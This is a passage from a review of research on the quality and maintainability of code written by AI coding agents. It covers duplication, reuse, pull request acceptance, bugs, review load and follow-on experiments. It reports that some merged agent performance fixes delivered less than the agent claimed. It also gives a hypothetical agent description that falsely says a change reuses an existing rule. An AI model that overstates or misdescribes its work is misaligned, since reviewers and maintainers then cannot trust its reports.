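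The result may also depend on how the tool grouped the files. Mao and colleagues worried that having two human matches for each AI file might inflate the human figure, so they repeated the analysis with one match each, and the difference remained. That worry makes sense only if the tool searched for duplicates within the AI files and the human files separately. If so, it wouldn't have counted an AI function that copied a human function elsewhere in the project, which is the kind of duplicate that reuse would have avoided.

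*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) compares whole projects rather than pieces of code. It covers projects that adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025 and matches each with three similar projects that didn't. It then estimates Cursor's effect using difference-in-differences. For example, if duplicated lines rise from 5% to 7% of an adopter's code but from 5% to 6% in similar projects, the estimated effect of Cursor is one percentage point.

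After adoption, the share of duplicated lines was about 7% higher than it would otherwise have been (5.35% instead of 5%, for example). The increase wasn't statistically significant, with a 95% range from a 2% fall to a 17% rise. Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, so the true effect of AI could be larger. SonarQube, which measured the duplication, usually ignores matches shorter than ten statements or 100 tokens (words and symbols), so it would miss the library's duplicate too.

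The most recent evidence comes from Marchezan and colleagues, who used SonarQube to analyze 50 established Java and Python projects in 2021, 2024 and 2026. All 50 showed signs of agent use by 2026. In the Java projects, the median share of duplicated lines barely changed, from 6.4% in 2021 to 6.25% in 2024 and 6.35% in 2026. In the Python projects, it rose from 3.35% to 4.3%, then fell to 3.55%. None of these changes was statistically significant.

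This is a weak test of what agents write because most of the code in these projects is old. The typical project grew by 6% to 8% a year between 2024 and 2026, so only about an eighth of its code was new. If that new code had twice the usual duplication, a project's duplication rate would rise only from 5% to about 5.6%, which would be hard to detect across 50 very different projects.

Marchezan and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing functions added between 2021 and 2024 with those added between 2024 and 2026. These two groups were similar in size and did not differ significantly in how closely their functions resembled one another. In Java, both groups were less repetitive by some measures than the functions from 2021. But the 2021 group was about ten times as large, which gave each of its functions more chances to have a close match.

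Their examples also show how ordinary duplication is. In 2021, before ChatGPT, the text-labelling tool doccano had nearly identical delete functions in two files, one for labels and one for comments. In newer code from an Azure sample project, two functions called `get_workspace_id` do the same job, one in the main program and one in the tests. An agent may have written the Azure pair, but the repository's history doesn't prove it.

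### Complexity, warnings and object-oriented design

On most other measures, the AI code in Mao's study was about as good as the human code. These measures included the number of loops, the depth of nesting and cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through a function. Many differences were tiny but statistically significant because the sample was so large.

Object-oriented design, which organises a program into classes, was also similar. Mao and colleagues measured differences with Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small. Java showed no significant differences. In C++, human classes inherited from longer chains of other classes (*d* = 0.22), and in Python they were slightly more complex and depended on slightly more classes (*d* between about 0.06 and 0.13). These measures describe individual classes, so they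 can't show whether the program has the right classes.

CodeQL, a tool that searches for likely bugs and security problems, raised fewer alerts for AI code than for human code, at 10.04 and 13.56 per thousand lines. The rate of high-risk alerts was nearly equal, at 0.51 for AI code and 0.52 for human code. The results varied by language, and in C the AI code had more alerts. The most common alerts in both groups were for unused or ineffective code, which is seldom dangerous.

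Commits containing AI code had more edits over the next 30 and 90 days than those with human code, and slightly more fixes. The matching may partly explain this, because Mao and colleagues took the human code from stable periods when the projects were growing slowly. Code written at such times would probably need fewer changes whoever wrote it.

Studies of whole projects are less favourable. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* found that adopting Cursor increased SonarQube warnings by about 30% and cognitive complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, by about 42%, after adjusting for the amount of code. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) applied the same general method to agents, dating adoption from a project's first agent pull request. Warnings rose by roughly 18% and cognitive complexity by roughly 39%.

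Marchezan and colleagues found no significant change in complexity. Code smells, patterns that often signal poor maintainability, were 7% less common per function in 2026 than in 2021. Their study had no comparison group of projects without agents, so other improvements over those five years could have hidden some harm from agents. They also chose established projects with at least 1,000 commits and several main contributors, where careful review may catch more of the agents' poor code.

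The unit of measurement may explain some of the disagreement. Mao and Marchezan mostly counted problems per function or per line, while the two adoption studies tracked each project's total. A project can become harder to understand because it has more functions, even if a typical function is no worse than before. The Cursor study adjusted for code size, which should remove part of this effect, so the difference in units is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement.

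Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, checked 302,600 commits by AI tools and found that 7.5% to 14.8% of commits, depending on the tool, introduced at least one problem. Nearly nine in ten problems were code smells, and 22.7% of all the problems remained in the latest version of the code. In one project, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined, and the resulting error remained for three weeks. Comparing agents with engineers would require the same rates for human commits, since engineers introduce code smells too.

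### Reuse by 2026 models

Most of the repository data come from older models. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models (GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3), each in two harnesses. Its benchmark, RepoReuse, has 75 chains of five consecutive requests in open-source Python projects. The requests describe what the new code should do but never name existing functions in the project that could help.

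Ma and colleagues measure reuse directly. They list the existing functions that a reference solution calls, then calculate the share that the agent's code also calls. If the reference solution for the library's login fix calls `normalize_card` and `find_member`, and the agent's code calls only `find_member`, its reuse rate is 50%.

The best combination of model and harness failed to call 24.3% of the project's functions on these lists, and Qwen3.7-plus failed to call about half. By the fifth request, agents had rewritten at least one existing function in 50.8% of the chains.

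The test counts an existing function as rewritten only if the agent's code doesn't call it but does call at least 80% of the functions it calls. The test also covers only functions that call at least three others, so it would miss the duplicate of `normalize_card`, which calls none. Simple helper functions like this may be the easiest to rewrite without noticing, in which case 50.8% is probably too low.

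These results show that 2026 models still often fail to reuse existing code, although Ma and colleagues didn't test the strongest ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The results don't show that engineers would do better. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the reference solutions and had to build them around existing functions, often obscure internal ones, so a sensible solution might not need every function on the list. As with private company code, agents may compare well with a new employee at reusing code but still do worse than employees who already know the codebase.

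## Agents' pull requests in public projects and companies

Maintainers of popular public projects merge most of the pull requests they get from agents, though a smaller share than they merge from people. Merged pull requests from agents seem about as likely to cause bugs as those from people. In companies that have adopted coding agents, engineers submit more code, but reviewers send back a larger share of it, and the amount of finished work has risen much less. These records cover far more real work than any benchmark, but it is hard to use them to compare agents with engineers because people choose which tasks agents get and which results others see.

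### Acceptance by agent and by task

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, studied 9,428 pull requests by five agents in 489 popular Python projects, with data up to November 2025. Maintainers merged 77% of the agents' pull requests and rejected the rest. They merged about 85% of people's pull requests to the same projects.

Acceptance varied widely between agents:

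| Agent | Pull requests | Merged, % | Merged after adjusting for the project, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 219 | 75.8 | 84.3 |
| Codex | 6,057 | 90.0 | 73.5 |
| Cursor | 541 | 53.8 | 63.9 |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,259 | 69.4 | 59.6 |
| Devin | 1,355 | 37.8 | 43.0 |

The last column comes from a statistical model with this form:

log-odds of merging = constant + agent effect + stage effect + project effect

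The stage is how far a project had got in its use of agents. The model estimates how often maintainers of a typical project would merge each agent's work. Codex's merge rate falls from 90.0% to 73.5%, probably because many of its pull requests went to projects that accept nearly everything from agents. Claude Code moves ahead of Codex, though not by a statistically significant margin.

Projects differ a great deal in how often they accept agents' pull requests. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of 1,262 performance problems that agents tried to fix, reports acceptance rates from 33% to 84%, depending on how often the project had merged its other agent pull requests.

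Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used a program to group the pull requests by topic, then merged similar groups into 24 kinds of task. They checked 100 pull requests by hand and found that 87% were in the right group. Documentation, dependency updates (new versions of outside packages) and tests were the most common tasks. They report most acceptance rates by task as ranges.

| Kind of task | Agents' acceptance rate | Change as a project's use of agents went on |
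|---|---|---|
| Automation workflows | 80% or more | stable |
| Typos | 80% or more | stable |
| Dependency updates | 80% or more | fell gradually |
| Documentation | 80% or more | fell gradually |
| Images and other assets | 80% or more | fell sharply |
| Tests | among the highest at first | fell sharply |
| Type annotations | 76% to 82% | stable |
| User interface | 60% to 80% | rose |
| Cloud services | 60% to 80% | rose |
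| New functions | 60% to 80% | rose |
| Refactoring | low at first | peaked early, then fell |
| AI features, model evaluation, JSON templates | 60% or less at some stage | low or unsteady |

Agents did best on narrow changes that a reviewer or an automated check can verify quickly, and worse on changes that depend on how the rest of the program behaves. Two Codex pull requests to the Kiln project show the difference. One adjusted test settings, and a developer merged it within about a day. The developer closed a later one unfinished after about five weeks, commenting that "Codex did a decent job, but I had to fix a lot".

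The table can't show whether agents are worse than people at writing new functions, because the study has no human acceptance rates by task. Maintainers may merge new functions less often than typo fixes when people write them, too. Changes to licences and access tokens had some of the highest acceptance rates, but they were the rarest kinds of task, with very few pull requests.

The stages in the last column of the table can cover different dates in different projects. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues took the time between each project's first and latest agent pull request and divided it into four equal parts. The final part might be a week in June for one project and the whole autumn for another. A fall in acceptance for tests could mean that people had started giving agents harder tests to write, or that reviewers had become stricter.

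Across all tasks, the adjusted acceptance rate was 65.4%, 63.7%, 68.2% and 67.7% in the four parts, with no statistically significant differences. When the researchers pooled the projects and followed each agent over its whole period of use, acceptance rose for Claude Code and Copilot, fell for Codex and Cursor, and had no clear direction for Devin. Benchmarks suggest that the models improved during 2025, but acceptance rates barely reflect this.

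### Merged changes from agents and people

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues then compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, drawn in equal numbers from the same projects and periods. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged agent pull requests with 5,081 human ones, but did not match them in this way.

Both teams measured differences with Cliff's delta:

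δ = P(agent's value is higher) − P(human's value is higher)

Each probability is for one agent pull request and one human pull request picked at random. A delta of 0 means neither group tends to have higher values, and 1 or −1 means the groups don't overlap. The table gives the size of each difference without its sign.

| Measure | Unmatched comparison | Matched comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 0.54 | 0.06 |
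| Files changed | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Lines changed | 0.32 | 0.02 |

The differences almost disappear when the pull requests come from the same projects and periods. So most of what Ogenrwot and Businge found probably reflects where agents work and what people ask them to do, though the matched comparison covers only Python.

The unmatched comparison of commits is also unclear. Ogenrwot and Businge write that people's pull requests often had more commits, but their totals average 18.3 commits per agent pull request (440,295 / 24,014) and 4.6 per human one (23,242 / 5,081). Both could be true if a few agent pull requests had thousands of commits. Without the full distribution, it is safer not to rely on either comparison.

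People's pull requests also deleted more code (δ = 0.45). This may matter for reuse, because replacing duplicate code with a call to an existing function usually deletes lines. In *Merged, Not Measured*, deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in the performance fixes that maintainers merged and 15% in those they rejected. The library agent's fix only adds code, while moving `normalize_card` to a shared file would also delete some. Deletion is a rough measure, though, because many good changes delete nothing.

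Agents described their changes about as well as people did, by an automated measure. Ogenrwot and Businge used embeddings from two models to measure how similar each description was to its code. Agents averaged 0.936 with one model and 0.825 with the other, while people averaged 0.929 and 0.782. A description can score well by covering the same things as the code, even if it is false. If the library agent wrote that its change "uses the project's rule for tidying card numbers", the description would score well even though the agent had written a second copy of the rule.

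In the matched comparison, agents' pull requests received slightly more comments than people's, with an average of 2.24 against 1.54, but the median was one comment for both. Maintainers also merged the agents' pull requests slightly sooner. Results varied by agent. Devin's pull requests had more commits and comments than people's, Codex's had fewer of both, and Claude Code's changed more files and lines.

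### Bugs and reverts after merging

A merged change can still contain a bug. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues looked for such bugs with SZZ, a method that works backwards from later fixes. It finds commits whose messages contain words like "bug", "fix" or "crash", then looks up which earlier commit last touched the lines they changed. It counts that earlier commit as having introduced the bug.

Suppose an engineer at the library writes a commit called "Fix login for new cards" that changes `clean_card_number` to accept a slash. SZZ would trace the changed line to the agent's pull request and count the pull request as bug-inducing, which seems fair because the duplicate caused the failure. But if the engineer had fixed the login page by only adding new lines, SZZ would have had no changed line to trace.

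Agents' pull requests were less likely than people's to contain a bug-inducing commit in each of the four parts of the projects' agent use. Only the difference in the last part was statistically significant (p = 0.021), and it was tiny. One result at that level in four tests is weak evidence that agents introduce fewer bugs.

It isn't strong evidence that they introduce equally many either, because SZZ makes a lot of mistakes. In earlier testing, the version used here found 67% of the commits that introduced bugs, and only 39% of the commits it flagged had actually introduced one. Suppose 10 of every 100 human commits introduce a bug. At that accuracy, SZZ would flag about 17, of which 6.7 would be real and 10.5 would be false alarms. If 20 of every 100 agent commits introduced a bug, SZZ would flag about 23, which is only a third more even though the true rate is double.

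The share of agents' pull requests with bug-inducing commits fell significantly between the second and third parts. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that reviewers had got used to agents' work or that the models had improved. The drop could also have occurred because people had less time to find and fix bugs in later pull requests before the data ended.

Counting reverts, which undo earlier changes, avoids some of these problems because a revert shows that somebody wanted the change gone. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Developers reverted 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, about half the rate for people's. Agents' code was also less likely than people's to contain warning signs of security problems (odds ratio 0.63), mostly because it had fewer hardcoded passwords and fewer commands that run arbitrary text as a program.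 Kraishan found that quality differed by vendor, so the Codex result doesn't apply to the other four agents.

Revert counts leave out bad code that nobody removes. A duplicate function, for example, would rarely lead to a revert, because the program works until the two copies diverge. Reverts can also be hard to count. Microsoft counted reverts of Copilot's work on its .NET software by searching for pull requests with "revert" in the title, and acknowledged that this may miss some.

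### Why acceptance is a weak measure of quality

An acceptance rate covers only the pull requests that reach a maintainer, and people usually filter agents' work before then. Suppose an engineer asks an agent for ten changes to a library, discards four, and submits six, of which the maintainer merges five. The public acceptance rate would be 83%, but only half of the agent's attempts succeeded. People discard their own bad drafts too, but they can discard more of an agent's because getting a new one takes so little effort.

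*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, but people had to revise 45% of the merged ones first. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises earlier research in which maintainers merged Claude Code pull requests less often than those the same developers wrote themselves in the same projects. Comparing work by the same developers removes differences in skill and reputation, but not differences in the tasks, because the developers chose which ones to give to Claude.

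Some rejections have little to do with the code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* lists three main reasons for rejection: reviewers abandoned the pull request, another pull request already did the same job, or the build or tests failed. According to Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, Peralta and colleagues read 717 agent pull requests and found that only 35.7% of the rejections happened because the agent had failed at its task. Acceptance rates can therefore understate agents' ability as well as overstate it.

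How carefully people review agents' pull requests varies just as much. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* reports that 44.3% of 230 agent pull requests merged in May and June 2026 had no human reviewer on GitHub. The share with a human reviewer ranged from 33.3% for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor, and half of the Codex pull requests were merged within 11 minutes of opening. This isn't necessarily laxer than usual, since Li and colleagues found no explicit review on three-quarters of human pull requests to popular projects. When someone reviews an agent's work, the reviewer is often the person who asked for the work. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports on 25,264 agent pull requests from mid-2025, usually reviewed by a single developer who also made any fixes.

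The best evidence that merged code can be faulty comes from people who ran it. *Merged, Not Measured* describes a re-run of 30 merged performance fixes:

- 18 delivered the improvement.
- 3 made the program faster, but by less than the agent had claimed.
- 9 made no significant difference or made the program slower.

Fourteen of the 30 fixes also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that its tests didn't cover. Some of those changes may be harmless, but a speed fix shouldn't change the output, and the maintainers probably hadn't noticed. No one re-ran a matching set of human fixes, so it's unclear how agents compare with human engineers, who also submit optimisations without measuring them.

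Company targets can weaken the measure further. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized company that has been committed since mid-2025 to doubling merged pull requests per engineer. Such a target gives engineers a reason to split work into smaller pull requests, and gives reviewers who share it a reason to approve them.

Pull requests are also becoming a less complete record of agents' work. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites GitHub's figure of more than 17 million agent pull requests a month in June 2026, but some teams have stopped using pull requests. Zed, which makes a code editor, built a tool that lets developers review changes within their conversations with an agent. By mid-September 2026, 33 people had made 570 changes to the tool's own code this way, and none of that review would appear in a dataset like AIDev.

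### Output at 718 companies

Company data avoid one of these problems because they include the finished work as well as the code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The August version covers 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, with about 300 million events such as commits, reviews, meetings and completed tasks.

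They use a staggered form of difference-in-differences, the Cursor study's method. Firms adopted agents at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take longer at some firms than at others. Suppose one firm adopts an agent in January and a similar firm adopts one in October. Between those months, the second firm shows what would probably have happened at the first without an agent. This works only if early and late adopters would have changed in similar ways without agents. If fast-growing firms adopted agents sooner, the estimated effect would include some growth that the agents didn't cause.

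Adopting agents increased lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Autocomplete and chat assistants had increased them by 12%, 9% and 5%, and of these only the increase in commits was statistically significant.

Finished work didn't increase as much. Chen and Stratton counted resolved issues in Jira, a program for assigning and tracking tasks, and completed "epics", which are whole projects or features. Both rose slightly, but the increases weren't statistically significant, and the estimates for agents ruled out an increase of more than 12%. To check whether firms had started putting more work into each issue, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each one would take an engineer, and found no change in the average.

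Much of the extra code seems to have been delayed in review. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the August version, reports that average review time rose by 49% and comments per pull request by 35%. The share of pull requests on which reviewers requested changes rose by 12 percentage points from a baseline of 13%. The size of pull requests didn't change significantly.

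These numbers nearly account for the missing output. Before adoption, 87 of every 100 pull requests went through without a request for changes. After adoption, there were 123 pull requests for every 100 before, and 75% of them, or about 92, went through without such a request. That is an increase of only about 6%, while the number that reviewers sent back rose from 13 to about 31.

A later revision is somewhat more favourable to agents. According to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, the November version covers 655 firms up to August 2026. Lines of code rose by 44%, pull requests by 35.7% and resolved issues by 13.7%. Chen and Stratton call the last estimate borderline, but it is higher than the largest increase the August version allowed. Agents may have improved during the added months, or firms may have learned to use them, but the set of firms also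 changed.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar pattern outside these firms. In their study of more than 500,000 GitHub developers, autonomous agents raised the number of commits by 240%, projects by 80% and releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use didn't rise.

### Why reviewers requested more changes

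The simplest explanation for reviewers finding more faults is that the drafts were worse. Pull requests stayed the same size, so they weren't finding more simply because each one had more code to read. Worse drafts would also fit METR's blind review, in which maintainers rejected most of the agents' patches that had passed the tests. Chen and Stratton allow for this possibility in their economic model, where AI can change both the quality and quantity of code.

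A shortage of reviewers explains the delays better than it explains the requests for changes. Woodruff reports that in the November version, pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer. People who already knew the code carried out 82.8% of the reviews, so a firm can't easily add review capacity by hiring. A long queue gives reviewers a reason to approve changes quickly, but they spent 58.5% longer on each active review.

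Stricter rules could raise the number of requests even if the code stayed the same. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that their company had started requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after such code caused outages. This was one of 21 interviews, so only a few firms may have such a rule. Even without one, reviewers may now request changes they once thought too minor to hold up a colleague's work, because an agent can make them in minutes.

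Automated reviewers could explain most of the extra comments. According to Pipeline Mag, AI tools wrote 23.3% of review comments. If that share holds at firms that adopted agents, the 135 comments after adoption for every 100 before would include about 31 by AI tools and 104 by people. But the tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests, so they can't plausibly explain the full 12-point rise in requested changes, even if they requested changes on every pull request they reviewed.

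Draft quality is probably a large part of the explanation, but the firm-level averages can't separate it from stricter standards. Chen and Stratton could distinguish the two better by checking whether reviewers at the same firms also began to send back more of the pull requests that engineers wrote without agents. An increase would mean standards had risen. Otherwise, the agents' drafts were the likely cause.

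Woodruff reports no significant change in bug reports per developer after adoption. This suggests that the extra review caught many of the faults that agents introduced, although a count of bug reports doesn't measure how serious the bugs were.

### Laxer review, with and without agents

Chen and Stratton's result conflicts with the common worry that people stop reading code carefully once agents write it. Awan (2026) tested this in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, which follows 669 developers in 103 public projects before and after the projects adopted agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive.

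Awan also followed 228 developers in projects with no sign of agents. Their reviews changed in the same way, which suggests that agents didn't cause the change.

Some changes remained after accounting for the control group. Developers who worked with agents wrote pull request descriptions that were 76.8% longer, and they did somewhat better on all three measures of testing. Their coding effort stayed about the same. The agents may have written the longer descriptions, so the added length isn't good evidence that the developers took more care.

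Developers of the control projects might also have used chat assistants, automated reviewers, or agents that left no trace in the projects' histories. If so, AI could still be causing the general trend towards laxer review, and Awan's comparison would have cancelled out part of its effect.

Company figures that have no control group have the same problem. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* cites an analysis of 22,000 developers by Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics. The analysis compares each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use. It reports that median time in review rose by 441.5% and the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%. Chen and Stratton found a much smaller increase of 49% in average review time. The two analyses use different measures and samples, but Faros also attributes to AI the effects of everything else that changed between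 the two periods.

### Speed and the amount of work merged

In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers worked on public projects they knew well, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. In a 2026 revision with newer tools, METR estimated that developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, but the margin of error included no effect. Developers had also held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably hid some of the benefit. Neither estimate measures how easy the resulting code was to maintain.

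Epoch AI has estimated how much work went into the changes merged into OpenAI's public Codex repository. It asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro how many hours an experienced engineer who knew the codebase would need to produce each change without AI, and took the median answer. It then added up the hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked.

In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of these working days contained at least 24 hours' worth of unassisted work, more than any engineer could do in a day. The share was 2.0% in the second quarter of 2025, but that was only about two days out of 101. It was 0.7% and 1.0% in the next two quarters, which had more data, so most of the rise came in 2026.

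The individual estimates are rough, since the highest of the three models' answers was 2.5 times the lowest for the median pull request. Epoch AI treats the results as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. The contributors also work on a coding agent for a living, so they probably use one better than most engineers.

Epoch's estimates also count unnecessary code as work. In the library's codebase, an engineer would take a few minutes longer to write `clean_card_number` than to call the existing `normalize_card`. If an agent writes the duplicate function, Epoch's measure adds those minutes to the agent's output, even though the library now has more code to maintain.

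## Experiments on building further on code that agents wrote

In two experiments from 2026, the share of tasks that agents solved was about 5 to 6 percentage points lower when they built on agents' code than when they built on people's. Most of the drop seems to come from behaviour that an earlier agent broke or quietly changed, and there is little evidence that badly structured code causes it. Over longer sequences of changes, agents often break existing behaviour, and their code grows longer and more complicated. The extra complexity seems to raise the cost of later changes more than it lowers their chance of working. In all these experiments, agents, not engineers, made the later changes, and nearly all the results come from models older than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

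### Poor structure or broken behaviour

An agent's change to the library's website could cause trouble later in two ways. One is code debt, meaning code that passes its tests but is harder to build on, such as the duplicate function `clean_card_number`. The other is what Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, call an inherited test failure. If the library had merged the digits-only edit, the next agent to work on the login page would have started from code that locked out guest cards.

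Distinguishing code debt from inherited failures matters because better design would prevent the first, while better testing would prevent the second. Repository data can't separate the two, since each change happens only once, on one version of the code. In an experiment, researchers can give an agent the same task on two versions, one written by people and one by an agent, and compare the results.

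### CodeThread: the same task on human and agent code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, ran such an experiment with a method they call CodeThread, which turns one benchmark task into two:

1. Take a task from a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified and delete the bodies of the functions it involves, keeping each function's name and parameters.
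2. Have a language model describe what each missing function did, and have an agent write the functions again from that description.
3. Keep the agent's version only if it passes every test that the original code passed and still fails the tests for the benchmark's issue.
4. Have the agent resolve that issue twice, starting once from the human's functions and once from the agent's.
5. Grade both attempts with the benchmark's own tests.

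In the library's codebase, the deletion might leave `normalize_card(text)` as an empty function. An agent would then write a new body. The follow-on task might be to make the function accept slashes. The check in step 3 ensures that both versions do the same job, as far as the tests show, and that the agent hasn't already solved the follow-on task.

Patel and colleagues drew 1,377 suitable tasks from four benchmarks, covering 78 projects and ten programming languages. They tested four models from 2025 and early 2026. Each model passed the step 3 check on a different set of tasks, so the main comparison uses the 406 tasks on which all four passed. The totals below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

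| Model | Solved on human code | Solved on agent code | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 216 | 191 | −6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 187 | 187 | 0.0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 | 173 | −9.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 | 192 | −6.2 |

Across all four models, the success rate was 51.2% on human code and 45.8% on agent code, a drop of about 5.5 points. The largest drop on any one benchmark was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro.

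In four of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, however, agents did at least as well on agent code as on human code. GPT-5 gained 3.1 points on SWE-bench Multilingual and 0.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. On FeatBench, a set of new features, Claude gained 6.2 points and MiniMax scored the same on both versions. The FeatBench comparison has only 16 tasks, so Claude's gain amounts to one task and GPT-5's 12.5-point drop to two. The study's conference abstract, *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, describes the drops as consistent, which is too strong for these results.

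The average drop was 4.05 points for bug fixes, 6.25 for new features and 8.21 for refactoring. This order makes sense because refactoring depends most on how the existing code works. But only 70 of the tasks were refactorings, and GPT-5 did 2.86 points better on them when it started from agent code.

Each model attempted each task only once per version, so luck affected many individual results. Across the full set of tasks, agents succeeded on only one of the two versions in 454 cases. The successful version was the human one in 64.3% of these cases and the agent one in 35.7%. That split is too uneven to be due to chance, but it also shows that agent code was often no obstacle.

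### Small changes in how functions handle errors

To find out what caused the difference, Patel and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 405 of these split cases to estimate how each of twelve features changed the odds that the agent succeeded only on the human code. Most of the features were standard measures of structure and length, such as cyclomatic complexity. None of the measures of the agent's rewritten functions had a significant effect.

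A change in how the functions checked their input or handled errors multiplied the odds that only the human version succeeded by 1.83, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 2.92. If the chance of that outcome would otherwise have been 60%, such a change would raise it to about 73%.

One example is a C function called `clusterManagerMoveSlot`. The human version returns zero when an operation fails, so the calling code can detect the failure. For certain error messages, the agent's version prints the error and continues. The existing tests didn't catch this difference, but it made a test for the follow-on task fail.

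Two other features were significant. The agent was more likely to succeed on the human version and fail on the agent version when it wrote more code for the follow-on task on the agent version, and when the task was easy for other models. Neither feature shows a fault in the earlier code.

Most of the gap remains unexplained. The regression has a McFadden R² of 0.069, where 0 means that the features don't help at all. A language model also examined 262 cases in which only the human version led to success and the agent's functions differed from the human's in more than style. It traced the failing test to that difference in 54 cases (20.6%).

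CodeThread also has no comparison group of engineers who rewrote the functions. A second engineer given the same description would probably handle some errors differently too, and some of those choices would conflict with tests written for the original project. The experiment therefore compares original code with replacement code as much as it compares people with agents. The models may also have seen the original functions and their published fixes in training, which would help them only on the human version. Nearly two-thirds of the 406 tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, where OpenAI judged about 30% of the public tasks broken, often because the tests were too strict about details.

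### SWE-Maintain: agents that continue their own work

Pan and colleagues built SWE-Maintain from the histories of 50 Python projects. It has 100 sequences of three real changes each. An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once on the developers' code and once on the code it produced earlier in the sequence. Each attempt starts with a fresh conversation, so only the code carries over.

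The researchers first replayed the developers' own changes in order and checked that the tests for every earlier change kept passing, except for a few that a later change deliberately made obsolete. So if an old test fails in an agent's sequence, the agent must have caused the failure.

They tested five systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This gave 1,996 pairs of attempts at later tasks. For the table's two success rates, an attempt counts as a success only if it passes the new task's tests and all earlier tests. The last column covers only the new task.

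| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | Success on developers' code, % | Success on agent's own code, % | Difference, points | Difference on the new task alone, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6 | 19.6 | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7 | 1.9 | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3 | 56.6 | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes them, and next task still unsolved | 619 | 54.3 | 57.0 | +2.7 | −1.1 |

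The share of new tasks that agents solved was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code, and every combination of system and model did worse. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. On the first change, where both attempts start from identical code, the results differed by only 1.8 points, in the opposite direction. The gap also grew from 4.0 points on the second change to 7.2 on the third.

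Two-thirds of the agents' starting points already failed earlier tests. These cases account for about nine-tenths of the 5.6-point gap (1,349 × 7.6 / 1,996 = 5.1). In 28% of them, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task. In another 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results, and in 26%, the code lacked a name or function signature that the tests expected. The causes of the remaining failures were unclear.

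A failure in unidiff, a Python package for reading lists of code changes, shows how one mistake can lead to another. Claude Code, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to add a function that reads such a list from a piece of text. The two versions differ in one expression:

```python
# The developer's version
return cls(StringIO(data))

# The agent's version
return cls(diff.splitlines())
```

`StringIO` makes the text behave like an open file and keeps the newline at the end of each line. The agent's version used `splitlines`, which removes the newline, so it failed its hidden tests. The next task was to make a related part of the program accept text as well. The agent used `StringIO` and succeeded when it started from the developer's code, but it copied the `splitlines` approach and failed again when it started from its own.

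The gap would probably be smaller than 14.0 points in a well-run project. Agents never saw the hidden tests or learned that they had failed them, and no reviewer sent their work back. The measure also counts an old failure against every later task until someone fixes it. The developers' code had no such failures because Pan and colleagues chose only sequences in which it passed the tests. Like METR's blind review, this experiment compares agents' first attempts with people's finished work.

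When the inherited code passed all earlier tests and the next task was still unsolved, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code (95% range −0.5 to +6.1), so they might do slightly worse or several points better. For the new task alone, the range is −3.8 to +1.6, so code debt might make agents do slightly worse.

Pan and colleagues also looked for features of working agent code that made the next task harder. They tested six, including extra lines, added complexity and the number of other parts of the program affected, and found no clear link. The agent failed on its own working code but succeeded on the developers' code in only 36 cases, so this test could easily miss a moderate effect.

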